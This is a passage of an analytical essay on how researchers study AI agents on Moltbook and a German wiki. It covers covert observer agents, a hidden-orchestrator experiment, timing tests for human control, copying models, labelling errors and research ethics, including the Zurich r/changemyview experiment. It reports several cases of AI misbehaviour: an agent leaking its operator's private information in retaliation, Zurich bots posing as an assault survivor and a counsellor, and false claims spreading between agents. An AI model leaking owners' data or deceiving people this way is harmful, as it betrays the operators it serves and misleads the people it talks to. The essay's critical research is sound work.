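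The observer's influence can also outlast the thread if an agent saves something the observer wrote to its memory, and agents do pick up one another's wording. *MoltNet* reports that agents on Moltbook respond strongly to social rewards, so an observer that upvotes interesting posts may also lead agents to write more posts like them.

A silent observer avoids all of this because, if it never posts, votes or follows anyone, it adds nothing to the other agents' context. But it can't see exchanges that require participation, such as a trade, a negotiation or a private conversation that starts with an introduction. A crawler could collect most of what remains, so a silent observer is most useful where reading requires an account. Silence may also be conspicuous in a group of five, though probably not on a forum where most registered accounts have never posted.

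### A hidden agent that does interfere

Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran 365 sessions with five agents each, all on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a named leader, some had no leader, and some had a hidden orchestrator that coordinated the other four agents without their knowledge. In 180 sessions, the group discussed a coercive scenario in which a building's management system made increasingly cruel demands. In the other 185, the group reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 of those sessions.

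Fukui scored the discussions with a "dissociation index". The index rises when agents write more in a private channel and use more protective language, and falls when they use more sexual language. With a long set of ethical instructions in the prompt, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.65, against −0.34 for groups with a visible leader, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. Groups without a leader scored −0.08. In the code review, by contrast, every group found at least one planted error, whatever its structure.

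Fukui concludes that hidden orchestration distorts agents' internal states in a way their output doesn't reveal, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The code review was too easy to show a difference between groups. The study used keyword matching to decide whether a group had found an error, but the same keywords appeared in all 60 sessions where the specification contained no planted errors. The index that Fukui calls "dissociation" is a count of words and private messages.

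Part of the effect came from the orchestrator itself. It used the private channel for 44% of its actions, which is unsurprising because it had been instructed that the other agents could not directly see its statements. A rough calculation from the averages per agent suggests that it accounts for about half of the extra private writing in its groups, compared with groups with a visible leader.

Fukui preregistered the study by filing his hypotheses and analysis plan on 15 March 2026, a day after he finished collecting the discussion data but before he analysed them. The plan did not include the comparisons between individual agents.

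In the comparison most relevant to observers, the four agents that didn't know about the orchestrator wrote privately in 11% of their actions, compared with 6% for agents in groups without a leader. Both sets of agents had identical instructions, so if the difference isn't chance, it must have come through the messages they received. Three times per session, the orchestrator edited and redistributed the group's messages, and the workers saw the result as an announcement that "Team policy has been updated".

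The orchestrator is only a partial analogue for an observer agent, because an observer doesn't rewrite other agents' messages or issue policy. The study shows what can happen when a hidden agent interferes, but it didn't test one that only reads. There is little reason to expect such an agent to affect the others, because they would receive exactly the same text without it.

### The observers in *When Prophecy Fails*

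Covert observers of people have changed what they were studying. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, the leader of a small group in the United States, predicted a catastrophic flood and promised her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had observers join the group under false pretences. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the believers held on more firmly and began to recruit. The group became a classic case of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

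Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, disputes this account. He finds that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its recruiting stopped. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Kelly worked from periodicals of the time, original notes by one of the book's authors and research into the members' later lives.

Kelly also finds that the observers took an active part in events. His abstract, which the forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* reproduces, lists fabricated psychic messages, covert manipulation and interference in a child welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events of the study.

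Kelly is one scholar interpreting the archive, but Riecken's admission alone makes it hard to use the book as evidence of how such a group behaves when left to itself. The group was small, so a few observers made up a good part of it, and members who took Riecken for an authority had reason to listen to him. An observer agent could gain similar standing by collecting karma or by answering questions more helpfully than anyone else. Either way, its message count would understate its influence.

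### Measuring the effect

To find out whether an observer has changed a community, researchers need records that don't come from the observer. If they rely on its notes, they can't tell a change in the community from a change in what the observer can see. On a public forum, a separate crawler can collect these records, starting some weeks before the observer enters.

To estimate an observer's effect, researchers need to compare the change in communities it enters with the change in similar communities without an observer. In a simple before-and-after comparison, an observer that entered Moltbook at its launch, just before comments per post collapsed, would have seemed to cause the collapse. Suppose that comments per post rise from 2.0 to 2.6 where the observer is active, excluding its own contributions, and from 2.0 to 2.3 in the other communities. The estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3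 comments per post. This assumes that both sets of communities would have followed the same trend without the observer, which is easier to believe if the researchers picked the observed ones at random.

With staggered entry, observers join different communities at different times, in random order. Only a few communities have an observer in the first week, and the rest serve as the comparison until an observer joins them. A change to Moltbook's instruction page would affect all the communities at once, while an effect of the observers should appear in each community after its own entry date. However, agents visit several communities and may carry an observer's ideas into those that don't have one yet, which would usually make the effect look smaller than it is.

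Researchers can separate the effect of an observer's posts from other influences by sending silent observers to some communities and active ones to others, with the same model, persona and reading schedule. A third group of observers could post the same messages as the active ones but disclose the study in their profiles. The difference between the disclosed and undisclosed active groups would measure the effect of disclosure, provided the other agents read the profiles.

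Such experiments need many communities. If comments per post vary between communities with a standard deviation of 1, researchers would need about 175 communities in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. If a community's figure from before the observer enters correlates at 0.8 with its later one, adjusting for it reduces the number to about 63. A study of five communities that finds no effect is therefore very weak evidence that there is none. Moltbook had 17,900 communities in February, which is enough to choose from, though many may be too quiet to use. Dozens of active observers would also be a much larger intervention than the single observer whose effect the researchers want to measure.

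Researchers can test some of an observer's effects without touching the live population. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts its tests of a new model from recorded production conversations, with identifying details removed, partly to make the tests harder to recognise. Researchers could similarly take a recorded forum thread, add the observer's planned message to one copy and an ordinary message to another, and have the same model continue both many times. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares agents' public and off-the-record statements and recommends varying the audience and its visibility, which researchers could also do with recorded threads. A replay measures only the immediate reply, and only for the models the researchers choose, but it could show which messages are most likely to disturb a community before an observer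 posts any of them.

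## Do the records show what the agents themselves did?

Even a complete record of Moltbook, made without affecting it, would show only that an account posted a given text at a given time. The agent may have decided to post by itself, its owner may have asked it to, or a person with the account's key may have written the text. If the agent did decide, it may have been following the platform's instructions or repeating what it had just read. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart using timestamps, archived instruction files and simple models of copying. The copying models hold up fairly well, but the timestamps are much weaker evidence than they first seem.

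### Telling people from agents by their timing

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the regularity of the heartbeat to look for human prompting. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by the mean interval.

Suppose one account's posts are 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours apart. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.09. Another account's posts are 0.5, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours apart. The mean is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.7, so the coefficient is about 1.2. Li treats accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced, so these two accounts would fall into opposite groups.

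The latest version of the study covers 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted at least five times, as the method requires. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. The human-influenced group is therefore about a tenth of all accounts, and 82% of accounts posted too little to be classified.

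An agent's posts can be unevenly spaced simply because it doesn't post every time it wakes. If it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is 0.71, which puts it in the middle group. To get below 0.5, it would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes. Many agents that no human ever prompts will therefore not count as autonomous.

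Interruptions raise the coefficient of variation more. An account that posts exactly every four hours for a week, apart from one gap of 44 hours, has a coefficient of 1.3 and counts as human-influenced. Moltbook shut down for about that long during the study. Li describes discarding intervals shorter than a second but does not mention discarding the gap left by the shutdown. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook's instructions also changed on 5 February, from a visit every four hours to one every half hour. An agent that followed both schedules exactly, with 30 intervals on each, would score 0.78.

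The method can also mistake a simple script for an autonomous agent, because a person can write a short script that posts the same advertisement every four hours. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day, but an agent that visits every four hours and posts once per visit makes only six. Some of these accounts may have switched to the half-hour schedule, and others may have been scripts that didn't use a language model.

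Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same statistic and drew the opposite conclusion. Of the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of their 40-day crawl, 99 had irregular timing. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. The researchers took this pattern of rapid bursts and long pauses as a clear sign of automation. They counted comments as well as posts, while Li left comments out, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but the timing of software can clearly be very irregular.

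Very short gaps between posts are better evidence than irregular ones. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) examined an agent called Dominus, which asked on Moltbook's second day whether it was experiencing anything or just executing instructions. That night it posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. No person types that fast, so software must have sent it. Such signatures rule out only typing by hand, though Lewis concludes that they rule out human puppeteering. An owner could have told the agent to discuss consciousness in ten threads, and it would have posted just as quickly.

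*Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, uses the method from *The Moltbook Illusion* but treats regular timing only as a sign of "automation-consistent behavior". This wording is more accurate because it leaves open who was behind the account.

### The shutdown as a check

Li had no accounts known for certain to be run by a person or by an agent, so the main check on the method is Moltbook's shutdown. The site went offline after Wiz found its open database, and when it returned on 3 February, every agent needed its owner to give it new access. Li argues that accounts run by hand would come back first, because someone was paying attention to them. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

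This check is partly circular. An account that posted before the shutdown and returned right after the restart has a gap of about two days in its record, and that gap alone can make the account count as irregular. Accounts that joined after the restart have no such gap. The 36.9% also doesn't match the 54.8% that Li reports for the whole period.

Elsewhere in the study, Li reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes the rise to agents on timers resuming before people did. Li counts both results as support for the method, although one explanation has people returning first and the other has agents returning first. The check is weak evidence for the method if either outcome would have confirmed it.

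Even the dates of the shutdown are uncertain. Li puts its start on 31 January in one place and 1 February in another. Only the later date fits the 44-hour length Li gives, but Li also counts 101 comments from four very active accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline all day.

Two other comparisons did not support the method, as an account's timing was unrelated to both the promotional language in its posts and the kind of X account that owned it. Li interprets this as evidence that the three measures capture different aspects of human influence, but one would equally expect this result if the timing groups had little to do with human influence. Researchers could settle the question by applying the method to agents whose history they know, such as the thirteen that Wilson and colleagues ran, and checking whether it recognises them as running on a schedule.

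### Viral posts and the comment flood

Li examined six themes that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, hostility to humans and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. For each theme, Li searched for the first post and checked the timing of its author's posts. None of these first posts came from a clearly autonomous account, and Li attributes four of the six to people.

Only four of the first authors could be classified by their timing. Three were irregular, and the fourth, who started the anti-human theme, was in the middle group. Even if autonomous agents start viral themes as often as other accounts, there is a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of the four is autonomous, assuming that 15.3% of all accounts are.

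Li attributes the anti-human theme to humans because its share of content fell from 0.43% before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. But references to "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li explains that by the platform's instructions, which had suggested the phrase. A drop after the shutdown therefore doesn't by itself show that humans wrote the content. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* reports that the owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said this happened "while I slept", which suggests that the agent acted on its own. But owners have reasons to exaggerate their agents' independence, so this doesn't settle the matter.

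The study has stronger evidence about four accounts that flooded the site with comments, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which strongly suggests coordinated scripts. Li infers that one person controlled all four, but the text of the comments doesn't support this, because it was more varied than that of ordinary accounts' comments.

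The four accounts wrote 131,399 of the comments Li had collected by that date, or 32.4%. Those comments are only 3.4% of the 3.86 million that Li reports for all of Moltbook over the two weeks. The crawl probably missed some of the four accounts' comments too, so their true share may be higher, but there is no good evidence that they wrote a third of all comments on the site.

### How owners influence agents without prompting them

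Better timing data would still miss much of what owners contribute. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' posts on X, using 43 features such as topics, emotional tone and sentence length. The agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This was true even of agents whose owners had written no profile description for them, so deliberate configuration is probably not the whole explanation. An assistant that reads its owner's files and messages every day may pick up the owner's interests and style.

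It is more plausible that owners influenced their agents than the reverse, because many of the owners' posts were older than the agents. Luo and colleagues go further and argue that agents can't have influenced their owners, because the owners' posts came first. However, they collected each owner's most recent posts up to 7 February, and some of these may be newer than the agent.

An agent may run on a regular timer, with nobody prompting it, and still write about its owner's hobbies in something like its owner's voice. So it makes more sense to ask who chose each post's timing, subject and wording than to classify accounts as human or autonomous.

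### Instructions from the platform

Moltbook's own instructions also influence what agents post. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 copies of the site's three instruction files from the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They compared each copy with the next and found six changes between 31 January and early March. They then measured activity for a week before and a week after each change, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

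| Date | Change to the instructions | Before and after | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect | An influx of new agents may have hidden it |
| 5 February | Visit every half hour, not every four hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% | A wave of token-minting posts in the week after |
| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | Actions on the first day: 32.9 to 4.0 | A flood of comments in the week before |
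| 14 February | No crypto promotion in the general community | Crypto posts there: 24,055 to 4,167 a day | Other posts fell almost as much |
| 25 February | A puzzle to verify each post, and looser rules on following | All posts: 12,176 to 31,629 a day | Two changes at once |
| About 1 March | Checklist rewritten | All posts: 33,868 to 17,616 a day | Several changes at once |

A before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of a rule such as the crypto ban. Crypto posts in the general community fell by 83%, but their share of that community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that other posts fell by 79%, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day. If the other posts indicate what would have happened without the ban, it accounts for only a small part of the fall in crypto posts.

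New agents were limited to three posts and 20 comments on their first day. After the limits were introduced, new agents still averaged 3.57 posts, so either enforcement was incomplete or the counts don't measure exactly what the rule limits. Nearly all the change was in comments, which fell from about 29 to 0.4 per agent. A limit of 20 would cut off the most active commenters, but it doesn't explain an average so close to zero.

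Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work, while gentle advice such as "upvote good posts" has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. The results of the March rewrite don't fit this conclusion very well. The rewrite told agents to treat replies on their own posts as their top priority, yet the share of threads the author took part in fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also told them to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Four days may have been too short to see the full effect.

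The comparisons have no control group, because every agent that fetches the file gets the same version. The dates are also approximate, since the archive shows only that a file changed at some point between two copies. The instructions still very likely matter, because agents fetch them on every visit, but the study can't provide a reliable estimate of how much each change mattered.

### Copying on the German wiki

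Before researchers call a pattern social, they should check how much of it a simpler process would produce. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports that 34.1% of messages in Moltbook's first three and a half days were exact duplicates, and that seven texts accounted for 16.1% of everything posted. Some of the duplicates were advertisements and others may have come from models stuck in a loop, but the two could not always be distinguished.

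The OpenAI agents that wrote on an old German wiki in June allow a better test, because the wiki's history preserves what was on each page before every edit. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, followed 1,201 usernames that had edited at least one page about the agents' test questions. They examined three choices that every agent faced, namely which page to write on, what to call itself and how to word its message. For each choice, they built a model in which agents mostly copy what is in view:

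- **Pages.** An agent creates a new page 26% of the time. Otherwise it picks a random line from the wiki's list of the last 100 edits and writes on that page. A page that takes up a fifth of the list therefore has a one in five chance.
- **Names.** An agent builds its username from three pieces, such as "Research" or "Helper". It copies each piece from one of the last 30 names 93% of the time and invents a new one 7% of the time.
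- **Wording.** An agent usually copies the form that it sees on the page, but sometimes follows a habit of its own.

For wording, take two ways of referring to the fourth round of a task, R4 and #4. If ρ is the share of R4 among the uses on the page, the chance that the next agent writes R4 is

P = μ₁ + (1 − μ₁ − μ₂)ρ,

where μ₁ is the chance that it writes R4 whatever it sees, and μ₂ is the same for #4. If both are 0.05 and R4 makes up 80% of the uses on the page, the chance is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77.

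These models reproduce the main patterns quite closely. In the page model, 8.4% of pages attract at least ten usernames, compared with 9.7% on the real wiki. The name model produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the real data. This second match is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the model's 7% rate of new pieces partly to get this number right. But the model also reproduces how often agents used each piece, from the very common to the rare, and its rate of new pieces is close to the 6% in the real data.

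De Marzo and colleagues' fitted values imply that agents copied about 91% of the time for terms invented on the wiki, 77% for choices between near-synonyms, and 72% for typographic habits such as capital letters. They give no single figure for how much of the agents' behaviour was copying. The percentages apply only to the choices in the models, not to the answers that agents posted, their methods for getting around restrictions or their decision to use the wiki at all.

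Some of the apparent copying could also have a common cause. Agents on the same page were often working on the same task at the same time, and probably used the same or similar models. If several of them had a question about OECD statistics, they might all have put "OECD" in their names without looking at one another's. The wiki records the text that was available to an agent, but not whether the agent read it.

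The best evidence against this explanation is that agents changed their wording. When an agent that had used one of two near-synonyms wrote on a page where the other was more common, it switched to the page's form 77% of the time. For the other kinds of wording, it switched about half the time. The agent's task and model were presumably the same as before, so the page is the most likely reason for the change.

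If copying explains most of these patterns, the term "collective behaviour" still applies, but it implies less than it seems to. The population did develop fashions in names, busy pages and local conventions, none of which existed in any single agent, but these patterns could arise without the agents agreeing on anything or sharing a plan. The patterns don't rule out a common purpose either, because the models leave out why an agent wanted help or offered it. De Marzo and colleagues point out that anyone who writes first on such a page can influence the agents that arrive later.

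Agents on Moltbook seem to behave differently from the wiki agents. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that Moltbook agents' posts barely moved towards those of the agents they interacted with. The two results are not directly comparable, because this study measured the overall meaning of posts and the wiki study measured the choice between specific words. But there are also good reasons to expect a real difference. The wiki agents had no memory from one run to the next and needed strangers to understand them, while a Moltbook agent has its own personality file and little to gain from fitting in.

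### When a language model does the labelling

Researchers usually have a model sort the posts, because there are millions of them, too many for people to read. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A language model first classified each of 228,684 Moltbook posts as benign or not, then sorted the others into toxic, manipulative and malicious. It labelled 12.88% as manipulative and 1.48% as malicious. Experts reviewed about 400 posts across all the categories and used the disagreements to improve the prompts. Disagreements were most common for manipulative posts. A security specialist also reviewed the posts the model had flagged as malicious.

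Zerhoudi and colleagues started with 44,376 posts that two people had labelled independently. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then gave every other post or comment the label of the closest cluster of examples. They classified 7.2% of 2.5 million items as malicious, almost five times the share that 10a Labs found. Their dataset covers a longer period and includes comments, so part of the difference may be real, but the methods also make different mistakes. Comparing meanings may still confuse a warning about a scam with the scam itself, as keyword patterns do.

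Errors matter most when a category is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are malicious, and a model catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 malicious posts and 198 harmless ones, 288 in total. The apparent rate of malicious posts is then 2.9%, almost three times the true rate of 1%. More than two thirds of the flagged posts are false alarms, even though the model labels about 98% of all posts correctly.

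If researchers know the error rates, they can correct the result:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true rate. But the false-alarm rate has to be known very precisely. If people check 400 harmless posts and find eight false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 4%. Using 1% in the formula gives a corrected rate of malicious posts of 2.1%, while using 3% gives a negative number. Checking a few hundred posts is therefore enough to find a model that often misclassifies them, but not to estimate a rate of malicious posts of around 1%.

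Reviewing every flagged post, as 10a Labs did for the malicious category, removes many false alarms but can't find attacks that the model marked as benign. A rate based only on confirmed cases would therefore tend to be too low. To estimate how many attacks the model missed, researchers also need people to read a random sample of the posts it marked as benign.

The labels in *The Moltbook Illusion* have a more basic problem, because Li used one model to score the posts and didn't check whether its scores agreed with those of people or other models. The study also lists 100% of posts as scored in one place and 0% of the extended dataset as scored in another.

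Even if the labels were accurate, a pattern in them might have nothing to do with agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) restricts its conclusions to "textual output flagged as agent-like by the rubric", because its authors didn't check that the accounts were non-human. They also consider the lack of a human comparison the study's most important gap. If the same labels were just as common in a Reddit forum about machine learning, they would reflect how both people and models write about AI.

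### What an agent writes about itself

An agent's statement about which model it runs on is weak evidence, as with the agents on Tencent's cloud that called themselves Claude. Such statements are also rare on Moltbook, where only 1.5% of profiles name a model. Of those, 89% name Claude, but this is little evidence about the other 98.5%. Verification doesn't help much. One account claimed to be Grok, xAI's model, and the real Grok account on X confirmed it. Astral Codex Ten reports that a person later admitted to arranging this with "an exploit" in Grok, which may have been as simple as asking it to post the confirmation.

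Agents' statements about their motives and experiences are even weaker evidence, because a model can write a plausible account of events that never happened. One Moltbook agent wrote that it "used to spend weeks" debating the right design for its software, although agents of its kind had existed for only a few weeks.

An agent's statements about its set-up can be more informative. Lewis points out that Moltbook was too new to be in the training data of the models agents used in its first days. When agents described the forum or their own memory files correctly, the information must have come from what they had been given to read. A correct description is good evidence that an agent had access to the files, but it is not good evidence that the agent felt exhausted after a day of posting, as one agent wrote.

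Researchers can also treat an agent's statement as a prediction and check it. Astral Codex Ten uses the example of an agent that complains about working on a cryptocurrency site. Researchers could check whether the agent really has such a project, and whether it picks something else when its owner next offers a choice. If both are true, it would be reasonable to say the agent dislikes the work, without deciding whether it feels anything. This check usually requires the owner's records, because the public post contains only the complaint.

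### What would support a causal claim

The most reliable way to show that something causes a behaviour is to change it for some agents, chosen at random, and not for others. Moltbook could have sent its new checklist to half of the agents' owners and kept the old one for the rest. Outsiders can run a smaller version of this experiment with their own agents by giving half an archived file and the other half the current one on the same days. A spam wave or a shutdown would then affect both groups equally.

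OpenAI could test the copying explanation by replaying a recorded wiki page to the same model with every R4 changed to #4. If the model also switches to #4, the page caused its choice. Outsiders could try this with other models, but a positive result would show only that such copying happens, not that it happened on the wiki.

Where researchers can't intervene, scripts that post through Moltbook's API without reading the instruction files could serve as a comparison group. If the scripts' activity falls as much as that of other accounts after the instructions change, the change is probably not the reason. Because agents fetch the file several times a day, a sudden shift within hours of a change would also be stronger evidence that the instructions had an effect than a difference between two weekly averages.

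Human involvement is harder to test from outside. An account owner's logs would show which posts followed a message from the owner and which followed a timer. With such logs from even a few hundred accounts, researchers could measure how often the timing method is wrong.

### From Moltbook to agents in companies

A sceptic would say that very little of this applies to companies. Moltbook is a hobbyists' forum where most agents have no task to complete and spammers are common. Of the agents with at least five recorded actions, 92.7% had gone silent before the end of the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues observed. Companies use agents for specific jobs, restrict what they can access, often have people review the results and rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. A bank therefore can't judge how its own agents behave from the rate of malicious posts on Moltbook or from a religion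 invented on a forum. Much more capable models have also replaced the early 2026 models that produced most of the Moltbook data.

On a more favourable reading, the same mechanisms exist in companies, where agents also read instructions from files and act on whatever text is in their context. OpenAI, not hobbyists, was running the wiki agents on a timed task, and they still adopted the conventions of a page that strangers had written. A company's shared documents and code could have the same effect, since agents read what earlier agents left there. False claims also spread from agent to agent in Microsoft Research's red-teaming exercise.

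The rates at which agents behave in certain ways on a platform can't be assumed to carry over to a company, because they depend on who joins the platform and what its rules are. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over, especially copying, which requires only that agents read and add to the same text. It is unknown how strong copying is among agents in a company, and it can be weak even in a very large population, as it was among Moltbook's agents.

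Companies are better placed to find out than anyone studying Moltbook. Their logs can show which files an agent opened before it wrote something, whereas researchers studying the wiki could only infer this. A company could, for instance, find an unusual naming style or a mistaken comment in its code and compare how often it appears in the work of agents that had opened the file containing it and agents that had not. Agents with similar tasks tend to open the same files, so the comparison would be more convincing if the company randomly varied which version of the file each agent saw.

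## When is it acceptable to observe agents covertly?

Researchers who hide a study from agents also hide it from the people behind those agents. Covert observation is therefore acceptable under roughly the same conditions as covert research on people: no open method would answer the question, the risk to anyone is small, an independent ethics committee has approved the design, and the researchers tell those affected afterwards where they can. A study that only reads public posts can meet these conditions fairly easily, but one that invites private messages from strangers' agents will often fail to.

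### Who could be harmed

Operators have the most to lose, because their assistants may repeat what they find in private mail and files. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that leaked its operator's private information in retaliation, which others in the community condemned as "digital arson". Agents also disclosed sensitive information in laboratory tests by Shapira and colleagues. A researcher who saves a post containing such information makes another copy, which will still exist if the operator gets the original deleted.

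Covert observation of agents can put people at risk. Some people post through agent accounts and may write things there that they wouldn't write under their own names. Others never chose to take part, such as a patient whose doctor's AI assistant describes its morning's work on a forum. The company that runs the platform can also suffer, since its users may blame it for a study it knew nothing about. It is much less clear whether the agents themselves can be harmed.

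### Are there any human subjects?

Chen and colleagues state that their study of Moltbook and similar sites "does not involve human subjects". They used public data from open APIs, looked for collective patterns and did not identify operators.

US rules give this argument some support. The Common Rule, the federal regulations on research ethics, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or uses identifiable private information. A language model is not a living individual, and a post on a public forum is usually not private. A study that uses a crawler to copy such posts and never links accounts to people will therefore often have no human subjects under this definition.

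An observer that writes to other accounts raises a different problem, because people may be running some of them. Chen and colleagues warn that humans may have written some of the posts, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which. If people run only 1% of accounts, an observer that exchanges messages with 300 accounts chosen at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of interacting with at least one person.

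Even researchers who only crawl posts may collect private information that agents have leaked about their owners. Under the Common Rule, information is private if someone provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not become public. An owner who gives an assistant access to a mailbox has that expectation, and arguably keeps it after the assistant has posted the contents. The information is often identifiable too, because Moltbook ties each agent to its owner's X account. Luo and colleagues compared thousands of agents with their owners' posts on X, so they were studying people, whether or not the agents also count as research subjects.

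Chen and colleagues also name three X users by their handles as examples of people whose habits changed through using AI, one of whom had given an AI their journal entries. They had posted about it publicly, so the risk to them is probably small, but the example shows how easily research on agents can become research on people. An ethics committee should decide whether each dataset and method needs review, since researchers have an interest in deciding that it doesn't.

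### *Tearoom Trade* and the rules for covert research

The classic dispute about covert research concerns the American sociologist Laud Humphreys. In the 1960s he observed men who met for sex in the public toilets of a city park. He acted as their lookout, which let him watch without joining in, and told only about a dozen of them that he was a researcher. He also noted their car number plates and used official records to find their names and addresses. About a year later, he changed his appearance and interviewed 50 of the men at home under the pretext of a health survey. In *Tearoom Trade* (1970), he reported that more than half were married and living with their wives.

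Humphreys's defenders argued that he could hardly have done the study openly, because an arrest could end a man's career and few would have talked to a known researcher. His findings also contradicted the popular picture of these men as dangerous outsiders. His critics replied that, because exposure could ruin the men, he should not have kept a list of their names, which the police might have seized. They also objected that he had lied to get into people's homes. Humphreys later conceded that he had put the men he interviewed in more danger than he had realised.

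Observing people and tracing their identities should be judged separately. Watching in the park recorded little that could identify anyone, and most of the danger came from looking up the number plates. On Moltbook, an owner's X handle can identify them as a number plate could, so a researcher can greatly lower the risk by never collecting handles.

US ethics committees can now waive consent under the Common Rule if a study meets all of these conditions:

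- It involves no more than minimal risk, meaning that harm is no more likely or serious than in ordinary daily life.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable information, they could not practicably do it with anonymous information.
- The waiver does not adversely affect the rights and welfare of the subjects.
- Where appropriate, the researchers give the subjects relevant information afterwards.

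The second condition is the hardest to meet when using covert observer agents, because without a pilot study, a committee has little reason to accept that disclosure would spoil the results.

### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview without telling its users or moderators. People in this Reddit community post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reconstructs the procedure and analyses the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released with Reddit's permission.

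For each post, the researchers' software generated sixteen candidate replies. A language model compared the candidates in a tournament, and the software posted the winner after a random delay. The experiment had three conditions. In the generic condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B replied without a profile of the author. In the personalised condition, other models first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In the last condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had earned deltas. The researchers also told the models not to worry about ethics because the users had consented, which was false.

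The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The experiment was therefore over before the protest began, although Jaidka and Ahmed write in their abstract that the backlash halted it. The moderators objected that AI accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and that the community's rules required people to disclose AI-generated text. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, and the researchers did not publish their results.

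In their defense, the researchers said that they had checked every comment by hand, that people come to r/changemyview to hear opposing arguments, and that the test would be realistic only if users didn't know about it. The university at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

The claim that there was no alternative is doubtful. As the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had tested its models on posts from the same community by having people rate the replies, without publishing them there. Ratings don't show whether a reply would have changed the original author's mind, but they would have been a reasonable place to start. The claim of minimal risk is even weaker, because someone who had survived an assault could have confided in an invented fellow survivor.

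The experiment had an ethics review, so it shows the risk of relying on one. The university's committee advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

Jaidka and Ahmed found that the accounts relied heavily on pretence. They claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background, in 43% of comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. A language model has never held a job or stayed in a foreign hospital, so nearly all such appeals must have been false. The accounts also relied more on authority and were more adversarial than people arguing in the same community. The released comments aren't labelled by condition, so the analysis can't establish whether the inferred profiles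 made the difference.

Text written by a machine can still be about a person. Jaidka and Ahmed treated their study as exempt from ethics review because it concerned "non-human" posts without personally identifiable information, but 46% of the comments referred to someone's identity. Although many of these references were to groups, such as teenagers, one comment called the person it addressed a centrist, and others quoted the user's own words.

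### When the audience is mostly agents

An observer agent on Moltbook would avoid some of the problems with Zurich's experiment. It wouldn't have to pretend to be human, because the forum is for agents. An invented story of assault is also unlikely to hurt a language model in the way it could hurt a survivor. The forum invites people to watch, so operators who send an agent there should expect strangers to read its posts.

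Other risks are greater with agents than with people. A person who answers a stranger's private message decides what to reveal, but an agent may reveal its owner's information without the owner knowing that anyone asked. The agent's willingness to answer therefore doesn't mean that the owner agreed to the disclosure.

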